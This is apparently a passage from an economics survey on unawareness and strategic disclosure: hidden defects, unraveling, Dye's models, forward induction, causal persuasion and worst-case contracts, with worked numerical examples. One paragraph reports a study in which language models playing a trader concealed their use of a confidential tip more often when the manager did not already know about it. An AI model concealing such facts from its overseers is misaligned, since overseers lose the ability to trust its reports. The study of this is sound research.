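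A defender of this approach can reply that ordinary decision theory also infers people's probabilities from their choices and does not tell them what probabilities to hold. Karni and Vierø follow this tradition and allow only bets that somebody can later settle. A patient cannot bet on a disease nobody has heard of, but she can bet that a treatment will leave her "neither healthy nor sick" in any sense now on the list, and an observer can check whether it did. The odds she accepts show how likely she thinks that outcome is. Vierø lists a 2017 paper by Piermont among several that study awareness of unawareness through choice. This work defines the suspicion in a way that lets an outsider test for it. It is less useful to a client who wants to know how suspicious she should be, because she must still decide which odds to accept.

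A receiver has a better basis for estimating the probability of an unlisted outcome than its value. She can record how often unlisted outcomes occur and adjust her odds. Vierø points out that an observer can verify that something unlisted happened, but not whether the person had expected it to be pleasant or terrible, or how she feels about it afterwards. For the same reason, two parties can write a contract that covers "anything not listed here" but not one that covers only the bad surprises.

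Grant and Quiggin look for evidence that could support a player's belief that she is unaware of something. In their model, she can never deduce this, because when she asks whether "something" is missing, the question covers only things she can already express, and she is aware of all of those. They therefore turn to induction. They say a claim has inductive support if she believes that it was true at some point in the past and does not believe that it was ever false. "There is something I am unaware of" meets this standard after one surprise and can never lose that support, since nobody can observe that their list of possibilities is complete. But the support is rather uninformative, because a person who has only ever overlooked one trivial thing meets the standard as easily as one who gets a nasty surprise every week.

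Grant and Quiggin recognize that such reasoning could paralyze people, so they add a principle to limit it. A person may treat her list of possibilities as complete when her experience suggests that the rest of the decision is simple enough. For example, if she has always noticed new possibilities at least three moves before they mattered, and only two moves remain, she can reasonably stop worrying about what she has missed. They accept that she will sometimes be wrong.

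The result is a judgment about whether to worry, without a probability. Grant and Quiggin use it to rule out certain actions, which is a step towards worst-case reasoning. They return to the sale of the firm, this time with an owner who has overlooked the innovation and a buyer who has overlooked the lawsuit. Each thinks the price favors them, and in an earlier analysis by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper they would trade. But the buyer can see that the owner has missed something. By symmetry, she should suspect that the owner sees something she has missed, and that it would make the purchase a loss. If she refuses deals of this kind, there is no sale.

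If applied everywhere, the rule would end trade between people who have thought of different things. Grant and Quiggin reply that it does so only when the deal creates no gains for the two sides to share, as in this example. An owner's willingness to sell alone is not evidence that he knows of a problem. Only someone aware of every relevant possibility can work out whether such a rule benefits the buyer, so she has to rely on how well it has served her in similar situations.

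A person's past surprises are a poor guide to future ones if a selective advisor has shaped them. Induction is safest when past surprises are a fair sample of those still to come. New diseases appear whether or not anyone wants patients to hear about them, but an advisor chooses which possibilities to mention, so the surprises his client remembers are mostly ones he was willing to reveal.

Suppose a buyer purchases many products, each with a special feature she has never heard of. Sellers explain the features that make a good product better, each worth 12 to her, and keep quiet about the harmful ones, each worth −12. If she estimated the value of the unexplained features from the explained ones, she would expect them to benefit her when they harm her.

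A better record would list what earlier advisors left out and the receiver later learned from someone else. Similar feedback helped receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The record would still be incomplete, because it would include only the omissions that came to light. The receiver could also observe what other people overlook. This evidence is harder to manipulate, since one advisor cannot control what everyone else has thought of, but she would learn little from it about who benefits from the gaps in her own awareness.

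The formulas also don't account for the advisor's incentives. In Halpern and colleagues' version, the probability of a surprise depends on the action the client takes. She needs the probability of a surprise given that this particular advisor recommended that action and mentioned nothing else. That probability depends on what he would have said in other circumstances, which depends on how he expects her to respond. Halpern and colleagues leave such strategic questions, including how people might exploit each other's mistaken beliefs, to future work.

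## What silence reveals when something may be missing

A buyer who cannot name a missing possibility can still ask which sellers would rather explain it than keep quiet. If she includes a placeholder for it in her reasoning, she can work out how much to lower her estimate of a seller who says nothing. An example with invented numbers shows how much this helps her. It is simpler than Heifetz and colleagues' model, in which the product has two dimensions.

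Both sides know that the good on sale is of low quality, and such a good is normally worth 4 to the buyer. She suspects that these goods may also differ along a dimension she has never thought of, and that one with a hidden defect would be worth only 2. She puts the chance that this dimension exists at 0.4, although she has no reliable way to estimate it. If it exists, the seller knows about it, and half of all goods are defective. A seller whose good is without the defect can prove it, but only by explaining the dimension to her.

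Out of every ten sellers, six have nothing to disclose, two can prove that their goods are sound, and two have defective goods. If all ten kept quiet, the buyer would pay the average value, 3.6. The two with proof do better by showing it, because they then get 4. That leaves eight silent sellers, two of whom are hiding a defect. The chance that a silent seller's good is defective is therefore 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the good is worth 4 − 0.25 × 2 = 3.5 to the buyer.

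The buyer's suspicion gives some sellers a reason to explain the dimension. If she suspected nothing, she would pay a silent seller 4, and no seller would have that reason. In Heifetz and colleagues' model, unsuspecting buyers do hear about features that make a product better than they thought. A suspicious buyer also hears from sellers whose news is merely reassuring.

But the unraveling stops there. For it to continue, the six sellers with nothing to add would have to prove that their goods are worth 4. They would gladly do so, but they can't, because there is no particular defect for them to disprove. The two concealers can therefore hide among them, and each gets 3.5 for a good worth 2. The buyer doesn't lose by this on average, because the concealers' gain comes from the other six sellers, who each get 0.5 less than their goods are worth.

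More generally, if the further dimension exists with probability π and a share *d* of goods are defective when it does, the chance that a silent seller is hiding a defect is

π*d* / (1 − π(1 − *d*)).

If *d* is one half, a buyer who puts π at 0.8 would pay a silent seller 2.67, and one who puts it at 0.95 would pay 2.19. The price falls to 2 only if a buyer is certain there is something to disclose.

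The sellers with proof disclose it because they expect her to treat silence as a bad sign. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, found that such an expectation can increase disclosure even when it is wrong. They used a game like Jin and colleagues', with secret numbers from 1 to 5, but gave some senders two numbers and let them reveal both, one or neither. These senders revealed a 1 or a 2 in 33.4% of cases, compared with 16.5% for senders with only one number. They expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing number, particularly if they revealed the other one. But receivers were no more suspicious than with one number, and in both versions their guesses about hidden numbers stayed close to 3, the average of all five.

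### Sellers who may know nothing

Accounting researchers have long known that a similar obstacle arises even when nobody is unaware of anything. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the firm's share price but not its future earnings. One answer is that a manager without a forecast cannot prove it, so a manager with a bad forecast can pass for uninformed, like the dealer who might never have had his machine inspected. Dye showed that managers then disclose news above a cutoff and withhold anything worse.

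Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, took the model further. Their equation for the cutoff τ, which *Random Disclosure Costs* extends, is

*q*(*μ* − τ) = (1 − *q*) ∫ *F*(*x*) *dx*,

where the integral runs from the lowest possible value up to τ. Here *q* is the chance that the seller is uninformed, *μ* is the average value of what he is selling, and *F*(*x*) is the chance that it is worth no more than *x*. The cutoff is also the price that buyers pay a silent seller. The left side measures how far uninformed sellers pull this price up, and the right side how far sellers with bad news pull it down.

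Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $1,000. If half of all dealers are uninformed, informed dealers hide any machine worth less than $414. This cutoff falls more slowly than the share of uninformed dealers. It is still $240 when one dealer in ten is uninformed, and $91 when one in a hundred is.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) shows that this failure can occur even when the seller does not always want a higher price. For a broad class of preferences, some information almost always stays hidden if the receiver is unsure whether the sender is informed. If the two sides never agree on the best action and the sender's preferred action responds weakly enough to the facts, disclosure approaches full disclosure as the receiver's doubt disappears. According to Farina and Leccese, laboratory experiments with possibly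 uninformed senders have broadly matched Dye's theory.

The same problem arises when the receiver does not know how much evidence there is. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a sender with a trading record can hide poor early returns by pretending the record is shorter than it is, because the receiver does not know how long the sender has been trading.

In Dye's model the seller may not know the relevant fact, whereas in the hidden-defect case he knows everything but there may be no defect to disclose. This makes little difference to the mathematics, but it matters to a buyer who wants to investigate. Dye's investors know that the missing item is a forecast, so they can look for signs that the firm prepared one, while a buyer who has never conceived of the defect does not know what records to look for.

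### What full disclosure requires

A suspicious buyer would learn of every defect if she knew the lowest value the good could have, what the seller wanted and that he was informed, and if he could prove that his list was complete. If an inspector could certify that a good had no further dimension to worry about, the six sellers with nothing to add would show this certificate, the two with sound goods would show their proof, and only the two concealers would stay silent. The buyer would pay the concealers 2. Removing one condition at a time shows why she needs all four.

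Without the certificate, the price a buyer pays when the seller is silent goes back up to 3.5. No real inspector could issue such a certificate. He can test a machine for cracks because he knows what a crack is, but to show that nothing else is wrong he would need a list of every possible fault, and neither he nor the seller can know that his own list is complete.

A third party can sometimes decide what belongs on the list. If a regulator's standard form has an entry for each known defect, the buyer will notice a blank entry even if she would never have thought to ask about that defect. She can then be skeptical about it in the ordinary way. But the form protects her only against defects its drafters thought of.

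Now suppose the certificate is available again, but half of all sellers have never checked whether their goods are defective and cannot prove that they haven't checked. These sellers stay silent, as do informed sellers with defective goods, and the price of a silent seller's goods is 3.33.

Doubt about motives can be even worse. If half of all advisors secretly work for a rival bidder, and so keep quiet about sound goods instead of defective ones, a good whose advisor stays silent is worth 3.6 on average. That is also what the buyer would pay if no advisor could disclose anything.

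The advisor's motives also affect which news he hides. Hummel and colleagues find that a manager who wants the highest possible share price withholds extremely bad news and discloses moderately bad news. A manager whose interests are closer to the investors' does the opposite. In one of their examples, the truth is a number from −50 to 50, the sender has an even chance of knowing it, and he wants the receiver to respond less than half as strongly as she would like to. The theory allows two outcomes, one in which he discloses numbers from −2.58 to 29.54 and another in which he discloses only those from −0.05 to 4.20. His silence may therefore mean that the number is very high or very low, or that he doesn't know it.

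A seller may also stay silent for private reasons unrelated to bad news, such as a worry that explaining a feature would help a competitor. *Random Disclosure Costs* treats such reasons as a cost that only the seller knows, and finds strong support for this in data on managers' earnings forecasts. Many of these forecasts contain bad news, which standard models without such hidden costs rule out.

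The last condition is a known lowest value. In the invented case, the buyer can assume the worst because she knows the good is worth at least 2. If a hidden defect could be arbitrarily bad, a seller whose good was worth slightly less than whatever price she offered would stay silent and accept it. Hummel and colleagues prove that full disclosure is then impossible even if she knows that the seller is informed. A buyer can know the limit without knowing what the defect is. Someone who buys ordinary shares outright cannot lose more than she paid for them, whatever she has overlooked, but a patient considering an operation has no such assurance.

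### Asking whether there is anything else

A suspicious buyer can also ask the seller whether there is anything else she should know. If he risks nothing by lying, this should not help her. The six sellers with nothing to add and the two concealers will all say no, so the good is still worth 3.5 to her after that answer. A concealer also would not admit to having more information without revealing it. Dye (2013) explains in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* that a firm that admitted having information would have to reveal all of it, because investors would assume the worst about anything it held back.

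Many people do answer questions, though not always truthfully. In negotiation experiments, Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, found that direct questions were particularly effective at reducing lies of omission but might also increase outright lies.

*Eliciting the truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* (Minson, VanEpps and colleagues, 2018) showed in a mock recruitment exercise that the wording matters a great deal. The 101 participants played hiring managers at a consulting firm where junior staff kept complaining about how the firm treated them. Each participant was promised a $1 bonus if the candidate, who was secretly working for the researchers, accepted the job.

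Only 12.1% of managers acknowledged the complaints when the candidate asked what they could say about the firm's current culture. Managers instead mentioned good news, such as free coffee and casual Fridays. When the question assumed that there had been no major complaints recently, 39.4% acknowledged them, and when the candidate asked how many there had been, all of them did. In an online experiment with 900 participants, no one admitted to minor misconduct at work when asked an open question about their conduct, but 28% did when the question presumed it.

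Minson and colleagues attribute these differences to what a question reveals about the person asking. A pointed question suggests that she already knows something and will press for an answer. Even the open question about culture mentioned the firm's past trouble, which a buyer unaware of the problem could not have done.

She could bluff by asking, "What is the worst thing about this that you haven't told me?" This presumes a problem without naming one, but Minson and colleagues tested only questions that presumed specific problems. They also found that people thought less of someone who asked assertive questions about uncommon behavior, so routine bluffing might hurt her reputation.

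What the asker already knows can affect language models too. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), two models, Gemma and Qwen, played a trader who had acted on a confidential tip and then had to say whether inside information had reached it. When the manager reading the answer did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, even though concealment brought no financial advantage.

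### When a false answer can be punished later

Asking is more useful if someone can later punish a false answer, because a seller who falsely says "no" has done more than leave something out. Some laws also cover omissions, such as US securities rule 10b-5, which Dye quotes and which forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes other statements misleading. Under such a rule, a seller who answers with a harmless detail may also risk punishment.

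In the hidden-defect example, the state could fine sellers who falsely say there is nothing else. The effect depends on the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of catching the liar. If no concealer lied, the buyer would pay 4 after hearing "no", so a concealer could gain 2 by lying. An expected fine of at least 2 removes this temptation, and the six sellers with nothing to add then get full value for their goods. If the expected fine is below 1.5, every concealer lies, because a buyer who expects this still pays 3.5 after hearing "no", which is 1.5 more than a concealer gets by confessing. Between these levels, some concealers lie and others confess.

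Compensating buyers, by contrast, can backfire. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies sellers who must pay buyers a multiple of what they overpaid if caught withholding information. As long as the expected damages are less than the overpayment, raising the multiple or the chance of detection makes sellers disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a silent seller, so more sellers stay silent.

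In the hidden-defect case, expected damages of half the overpayment would raise the price a silent seller receives from 3.5 to about 3.71. A seller who conceals the defect would keep about 2.86 after damages, still more than the 2 he would get by disclosing it. A seller whose good is worth 3.6 because of a mild defect would have disclosed it when silent sellers received 3.5, but would now stay silent. Honest sellers benefit, however, because they also receive the higher price and pay no damages.

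If the expected damages exceeded the overpayment, hiding bad news would no longer be profitable. But Dye notes that investors typically recover far less in securities lawsuits than they lost.

Later work qualifies Dye's result. In *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes*, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2024) describe a model by Schantl and Wagenhofer in which withholding information also harms managers' reputations, which leads them to disclose very bad news. In Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's own model, managers can switch between candor and selective silence over time, and within a middle range, higher damages make them more candid. They also cite Field, Lowry and Shu (2005), who found that firms at greater risk of lawsuits were more likely to warn investors about poor earnings.

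Most of these models assume that a court will eventually learn exactly what the seller knew. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski call this "delayed omniscience" and consider it a strong assumption. It is even stronger when the court must learn whether he had thought of something. Discovering a defect proves that it existed, but not that the seller was aware of it. His later behavior sometimes shows that he was. Jung and Kwon suggest that managers reveal earlier concealment when they respond to bad news from elsewhere with information showing that it is less bad than investors feared.

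Gietzmann and Ostaszewski instead base damages on how far the firm's value turns out to be below what the market expected after its silence, so the court does not have to find out what the managers knew. A similar rule for sellers would suit a buyer who could not have named the defect in advance, but it would also penalize sellers who were honestly unaware of it. Those sellers would have good reason to reply that they know of nothing else but cannot rule anything out, and sellers who are hiding a defect could then give the same answer.

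Punishment also depends on someone noticing that something was wrong. A hidden defect in a machine may eventually cause a breakdown, but an investor whose broker never mentioned exchange rates would get no such warning.

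## What the advisor's choice of topics reveals

When an advisor raises a possibility that the receiver has never considered, she can ask why he didn't keep quiet. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction. A player assumes that another player's earlier move was deliberate and works out what he must have known or wanted for it to make sense. Heifetz and colleagues find it plausible that people reason this way when someone has just made them aware of something.

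### Working out why he mentioned it

They illustrate this with a variant of a game from Ozbay's *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (2007). The world can be in state A, B or C. The decision maker has heard only of A, so she takes for granted that the state is A. The announcer knows which of four situations holds: A is certain, B is certain, C is certain, or all three are equally likely. He can tell her that B exists, that C exists, both or neither, but nothing about how likely they are. She then chooses left, middle or right, and they each receive the amount in the table.

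| State | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If he says nothing, she chooses left. If he mentions only B, she can picture three situations: A is certain, B is certain, or each has an even chance. But if he had known that A was certain, he could have guaranteed himself 3 by staying silent, and mentioning B would only have risked changing her mind. She therefore rules out that situation and chooses middle, which is best in the other two.

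If he mentions only C, she still chooses left, which is never worse than right and is better if there is any chance of A. If he mentions both B and C, she again considers when he would have done better to say less. If A or C were certain, he would have stayed silent, because she would then have chosen left, the best choice in either case. If B were certain, he would have mentioned only B. The remaining possibility is that all three are equally likely, so she chooses right, which yields 2, while the other choices average 1.67.

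The announcer has only named states, but the listener has inferred something about their probabilities. As with the dealer and his machines, her inference depends on the announcer being cautious. If he could be sure that she would choose left anyway, he would lose nothing by mentioning B when A was certain. Ozbay reached the same answer by adding a similar requirement to an equilibrium.

The players' identical payoffs also matter, because they closely tie the announcer's reasons for speaking to the facts the listener cares about. By contrast, the broker who told his client about a second asset earned more if she bought it. She can work out that he wants the sale, but she can't learn from this whether the asset suits her.

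Forward induction is also less reliable when an advisor says something that no careful person would say. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, one player can take a safe 6 or let a second player move. She can let him move in two ways, one that earns her at most 6 and one that pays off only if he blunders. If he thinks she is rational but not necessarily cautious, he will conclude that she chose the first. If he thinks she is cautious, he will conclude that she is hoping for a blunder, because a cautious player would not risk a safe 6 to get at most 6. The two conclusions call for different replies, and Heifetz and colleagues consider both sensible. Advisors could easily say such careless things in practice, since some sellers in Li and Schipper's experiment naively mentioned a feature that they should have kept quiet about.

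### What suppliers bring up and what they leave out

The client in Francetich and Schipper's model can reason the same way. She has not thought of every level a contractor's costs could take, and the contractor can tell her about the missing levels before she draws up a menu of contracts. Each contract sets a quantity and a price, and he picks one or walks away.

An invented example shows what he gains by speaking. A supplier's cost per unit is $0.99, $1.99 or $2.99, with equal probability. The buyer values the first unit at $9.50 and each further unit at $1 less than the one before. She has thought of the two lower costs but not the highest. The table shows which contract each supplier would choose, with profits rounded to the nearest dollar.

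| Supplier's unit cost | If he says nothing | Profit | If he mentions $3 costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 units for $16 | $7 | 9 units for $21 | $12 |
| $2 | 7 units for $14 | $0 | 7 units for $19 | $5 |
| $3 | no deal | $0 | 5 units for $15 | $0 |

The supplier with $3 costs has to speak up to get a deal, and makes five cents. The other two speak up because they benefit from the comparison with him. Once the buyer wants a contract that he would accept, she has to pay the cheaper suppliers enough to stop them from choosing it too, so both get $5 more for the same goods.

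Because all three suppliers gain by mentioning the $3 level, the buyer learns nothing about which one she is dealing with. She still benefits on average, since she can now buy from suppliers who otherwise would not have sold to her. But if her supplier has one of the costs she already knew about, she loses $5 because he mentioned the $3 level.

With more than three cost levels, a buyer who infers too much from a disclosure can discourage it. In an example with five levels, Francetich and Schipper suppose that the buyer takes any mention of the highest cost level as a sign that the supplier's own cost is one of the two highest. The lowest-cost supplier would then earn more by staying quiet (278.98) than by mentioning the highest level (277.92).

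Suppose the buyer knows that a supplier's costs may be $2 or $3 per unit but has never thought of $1. She offers a choice of two contracts, 8 units for $22 or 6 units for $18. A supplier with $1 costs takes the larger contract and makes $14. If he told her that costs could be $1, she would infer that his were, because suppliers with higher costs would get worse terms if she knew. She would then offer him about $9 for 9 units, leaving him a few cents. So no supplier mentions the $1 level. Francetich and Schipper sum up their results as "Bad news are sometimes shared, good news are always withheld."

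They acknowledge that a buyer who learns of one overlooked cost may suspect others, but in their model she cannot act on that suspicion. They add that officials and executives often have to justify their decisions, and that legislators rarely approve money for something unspecific.

In the invented example, however, a suspicious buyer can do slightly better. She can think of a cost of $1 even though she may not know why costs would be that low. She could add a contract for 9 units at $23. Neither supplier she knows about would choose it, so adding it costs her nothing if there are no cheaper suppliers. A supplier with $1 costs would prefer it by one cent, and the buyer would get a ninth unit, worth $1.50 to her, for $1. Francetich and Schipper allow such contracts in their model but call them "redundant", because no supplier the buyer has thought of would choose them.

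This recovers only 50 cents. To take back more of the cheap supplier's $14, she would have to offer the others less attractive terms. She could use the menu from the table, with 9 units for $21, 7 for $19 and 5 for $15. Compared with the menu that includes the extra contract, it earns her $2 more from a supplier with costs of $1 but 50 cents less on average from the others. She gains from the change only if more than one supplier in five has costs of $1, and she has no good way to estimate that share.

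The topics suppliers raise give her some evidence about the direction of what she is missing. If they only bring up reasons for costs to be higher, she should suspect that most of the reasons she has not heard point to lower costs.

### A true fact that supports a false conclusion

An advisor can also mislead by raising a new topic that is true and relevant. In *Causal Persuasion*, Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026) study a sender who chooses which variables to tell a receiver about. The receiver sees accurate data on how the variables she knows about are related. A demanding receiver accepts that one variable causes another only if this is true in every causal explanation that uses the variables she knows about and fits the data.

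In the main example, people with an MBA earn more than people without one, but only because ability and social skills increase both earnings and the chance of getting the degree. An employee who knows only about degrees and earnings isn't persuaded that an MBA raises earnings, since high earners might be more likely to get one. A business school then tells her about a third variable, job experience, which does raise earnings.

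A simpler version with invented numbers shows why this changes her mind. Half of all people are talented and half are experienced, and the two are unrelated. Everyone earns $50,000, plus $20,000 if talented and another $20,000 if experienced. Three quarters of talented people have an MBA, compared with one quarter of the rest. The employee has never thought of talent.

She sees that people with an MBA earn $10,000 more on average, and that experienced and inexperienced people are equally likely to have one. She rules out high earnings as a reason for taking an MBA, because experienced people earn more and would then have more MBAs. Among people who earn $70,000, 75% of the inexperienced have an MBA, compared with 25% of the experienced. She would expect this if an MBA and experience were two separate routes to higher pay. No other explanation using these three variables fits, so she concludes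 that the degree raises earnings.

Her employer, who would have to pay for the course, now wants to correct her. In the simple version, the employer only has to tell her about talent, because equally talented people earn the same on average with or without an MBA. In Burkovskaya and Starkov's version, the employer has to tell her about both ability and social skills. If it mentions only ability, she still sees that people with MBAs earn more than others of equal ability, so she keeps believing in the degree. The employer therefore has to mention every common cause, of which there could be dozens, whereas the school needed only one variable.

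Burkovskaya and Starkov prove that an advisor cannot convince a demanding receiver that an effect is the cause, whichever variables the advisor selects. If high earnings really led people to take MBAs, the school could not persuade her that MBAs led to high earnings. But it could still mislead her about variables that are related only because something else affects them both.

Other advisors can exploit the same weakness. Suppose there is also a lottery for places on the course, which affects who gets an MBA but not what anyone earns. An employer who speaks first can tell the employee about the lottery and convince her that high earnings lead people to take MBAs, which is just as false. If the school then tells her about experience, no explanation using the variables she knows fits all the data, so the school has no coherent story. The employer's simple argument fails in the same way if the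 school speaks first.

### Suspecting a hidden cause

The employee in this model never considers that there may be variables she has not heard of. Burkovskaya and Starkov see a difficulty in letting her do so, because a hidden common cause, such as "God's will", can explain any data. They note that many conspiracy theories work the same way. They also cite Gottesman's argument that, in a somewhat related setting, a receiver does best to leave out unrelated variables that the sender has not suggested, even when she takes the sender's motives into account.

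One proposal is that an employee who suspects missing variables could apply Occam's razor and assume a hidden cause only when nothing else fits the data. An existing algorithm, IC\*, can look for causal structures that include unobserved variables. If she knew about both experience and the lottery, she would realize that something she had not heard of must affect both MBAs and earnings, and she would get the causal structure right. An employee who did not suspect missing variables would be left with data she could not explain.

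This works because the two facts conflict with any explanation that leaves out a hidden cause. If she has heard only about experience, the school's story fits the data perfectly, and she will still believe it if she considers hidden causes only as a last resort. To avoid this mistake, she has to allow for a hidden cause even when the data do not require one.

That makes it harder for her to accept true claims. In a second hypothetical world, talent plays no part and half of all people have an MBA, regardless of experience. The degree itself raises the chance of a $20,000 promotion from 25% to 75%. The records of degrees, experience and earnings would be identical to those in the first world, so an employee who allows for a hidden common cause must withhold judgment in both. This saves her the cost of a useless degree in the first world, but may lead her to pass up $10,000 a year on average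 in the second.

Stronger evidence could still convince her. Burkovskaya and Starkov describe another way to establish a causal claim, using two unrelated variables that affect earnings only through the degree. The lottery might be one and living near a business school the other. Suppose that, among people with an MBA, lottery winners earn the same as other graduates. If talent raised both earnings and the chance of getting onto the course, winners would be less talented on average, because some got in by luck. They would therefore earn less, so equal earnings count against a hidden common cause. A wary employee can accept this evidence, but the school must disclose two suitable variables instead of one, and they may not exist.

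Asking why the school mentioned experience does not help her much. The school wants to sell courses, and mentioning experience helps it do so equally well whether or not the degree is useful. She could treat the lack of stronger evidence as a bad sign, reasoning that a school with a useful degree would have offered it, but only if she knew what such evidence looks like and whether the school could have had it.

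### Reasons she cannot reconstruct

Forward induction, like unraveling, requires the receiver to consider what else the advisor could have said, but she is unaware of some of those alternatives.

Suppose we change Ozbay's game so that the announcer earns a commission whenever the decision maker chooses middle, and nothing otherwise. The decision maker knows this, so she no longer takes his mention of B as evidence about the state. If she gives equal weight to the three situations she can picture, B has a 50% chance overall. Middle is then worth 2.5 to her, compared with 2 for right and 1.5 for left, so she chooses middle.

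But he would also mention only B if he knew that C was certain, and then middle gives her nothing. If the four original situations are equally likely, she gets 1.67 on average, less than the 2 she would get from right. She chooses badly even though she has correctly allowed for his motives, because one of the situations he might be in involves a state she has never heard of.

Suspecting that she is unaware of something does not tell the investor which of her broker's statements to doubt, since he could have a hidden reason for any of them. She can correctly explain why he mentioned the second asset, but that explanation gives her no reason to think of the exchange rate. She would have better grounds for suspicion if he did something that his known interests could not explain. Similarly, the employee discovers a hidden cause only when the facts she has heard do not fit together. A selective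 advisor can avoid providing such a clue by mentioning only things he has an obvious reason to mention.

The decision maker in the modified game could have protected herself by choosing right, which pays 2 in every state. But she knows only that it pays 2 in A and B, and cannot check what it would pay in a state she has never heard of.

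## Worst-case reasoning and what it needs to work

In the modified version of Ozbay's game, the decision maker chose middle because she weighed the states she knew about by their probabilities. If she had compared the worst outcome of each choice instead, she would have chosen right, because left and middle each pay nothing in one of the two states she knew about, while right pays 2 in both.

Economists call this the maxmin rule. If *u*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff from action *a* in state *s*, and *S* is the list of states she has in mind, the rule is to

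choose *a* to maximize the minimum of *u*(*a*, *s*) over all *s* in *S*.

She doesn't need probabilities or an opinion about why the announcer mentioned B. But the rule covers only the states on her list, so she would have chosen right even if its payoff in C had been −10.

### A guarantee instead of an inference

Worst-case reasoning is easy to confuse with skepticism because the two can lead to the same behavior. A skeptical buyer pays $100 for a machine without a report because she infers that dealers with better machines would have shown their reports. A buyer who follows the maxmin rule pays no more than $100 because that is the lowest value on her list.

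The skeptical buyer and the maxmin buyer respond differently when the dealer's situation changes. If half of all dealers have never had their machines inspected, the skeptical buyer pays $333. If the appraiser may secretly work for a rival bidder, the skeptical buyer can't tell what his silence means. The maxmin buyer's limit stays at $100 in both cases. The maxmin rule is therefore useful against an advisor whose interests the buyer can't make out, but it would also lead her to turn down an honest, uninformed dealer who asked for $150.

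The decision maker's limit depends on the lowest possible value, which is harder to know when her list of possibilities may be incomplete. Suppose a saver is choosing between a deposit, a bond and a fund. She knows about good and bad years, and adds a placeholder for anything else. At first she believes the unknown could affect only the bond and the fund.

| Option | Good year | Bad year | Something else |
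|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bond | 4 | 3 | ? |
| Fund | 9 | 1 | ? |

Without the last column, she would choose the bond, which never pays less than 3. With it, her choice depends on what she puts in place of the question marks. If she can't put a limit on how bad the unknown might be, the bond and the fund tie, and the deposit beats them both. The deposit would still win if the bond paid 400 in good years and 300 in bad ones. If she realizes that banks may also fail in ways she has never considered, all three options tie and the rule can't help her choose.

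A guaranteed minimum payoff helps her only if it is high enough. If all three options are exposed to the unknown case and none can pay less than 0, they still tie at 0. If none can pay less than 2.5 in the unknown case, the worst outcomes are 2 for the deposit, 2.5 for the bond and 1 for the fund, so she chooses the bond. To use the rule, she has to know how bad the unknown case could be and which options it could affect, even though she can't say what it is.

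### Taking the limit from known outcomes

One way to avoid the tie is to give each option its own worst case. In Alon's *Worst-case expected utility* (2015), a person behaves as if she had added one state to her list, standing for some unforeseen event. In that state, each option has the worst consequence that it has in any of the known states. She then calculates expected utility as usual:

*V*(*f*) = (1 − ε) × (expected utility of *f* in the known states) + ε × (lowest utility of *f* in any known state),

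where ε is the probability she gives to the added state. Karni and Vierø, by contrast, assign the unknown the same value for every option.

If good and bad years are equally likely, the fund is worth 5 on average and the bond 3.5. The saver chooses the fund if ε is below about 43% and the bond if it is higher. She never chooses the deposit, because even the bond's worst known payoff is better than the deposit's.

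The formula always gives an answer, but it assumes that the unforeseen event will be no worse than the worst outcome the buyer has already imagined. She has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit, so the lowest value she can picture for a $100 share is $100. She would buy at that price for any ε below 1, even though the lawsuit could reduce the share's value to $80.

### Taking the limit from the other side's interests

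*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) finds a limit that does not depend on what the worried party can imagine. In its model, an employer hires a worker and can observe what he produces but not what he does. She knows some of the actions open to him and suspects there are others. She judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could give her, whatever those other actions are.

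Suppose she offers him a third of the output and knows of an action that would give him an expected 400 after his costs. He may do something she has never thought of, but only if he expects at least 400 from it after costs. She keeps twice what he is paid, so her expected share is at least 800.

The same argument works for any share α. Let *V*₀ be the most he can expect, after costs, from the actions she knows about. Having more actions to choose from can't make him worse off, so he ends up with at least *V*₀, and his pay before costs must be at least that much too. She keeps (1 − α)/α times his pay, so her expected profit is at least

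((1 − α)/α) × *V*₀.

A larger share raises *V*₀ but leaves her with less of the output. If the known action costs him *c* and produces *y* on average, the best share is √(*c*/*y*), which guarantees her (√*y* − √*c*)². For example, if the action costs 400 and produces 1,600, she should offer him half, which guarantees her 400. Offering a third would guarantee her 267, and 60% would guarantee her 373.

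Other kinds of contract can leave her with very little. Suppose the known action always produces 1,600, and she offers a flat bonus of 800 for producing at least 1,000. He would again get 400 from the known action. But if he also has a costless action that produces 1,000 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise, he will use it, and she will make only about 100 on average.

Carroll proves that no contract gives a better guarantee than the best fixed share. A graph of pay against output shows why. Any contract is a curve on this graph. Each action leads to some average output and average pay, which is a point in the region that the curve spans. The worker will not accept average pay below *V*₀, so only the points at or above that level matter. At the point among these where the employer's profit is lowest, we can draw a straight line that touches the edge of the region.

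This line is itself a contract that pays at least as much as the original at every level of output, so the worker can still count on at least *V*₀. Along the line, her profit rises in proportion to his pay, so her guarantee is no lower than before. If the line includes a fixed payment, she can drop it without changing what he does, which leaves a plain share of output.

The result is the same if the employer allows for just one extra action, so she does not have to imagine anything outlandish. Offering a menu of contracts doesn't improve her guarantee. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) shows that she can improve it by choosing at random between different shares, provided she believes that randomizing can protect her from the worst case.

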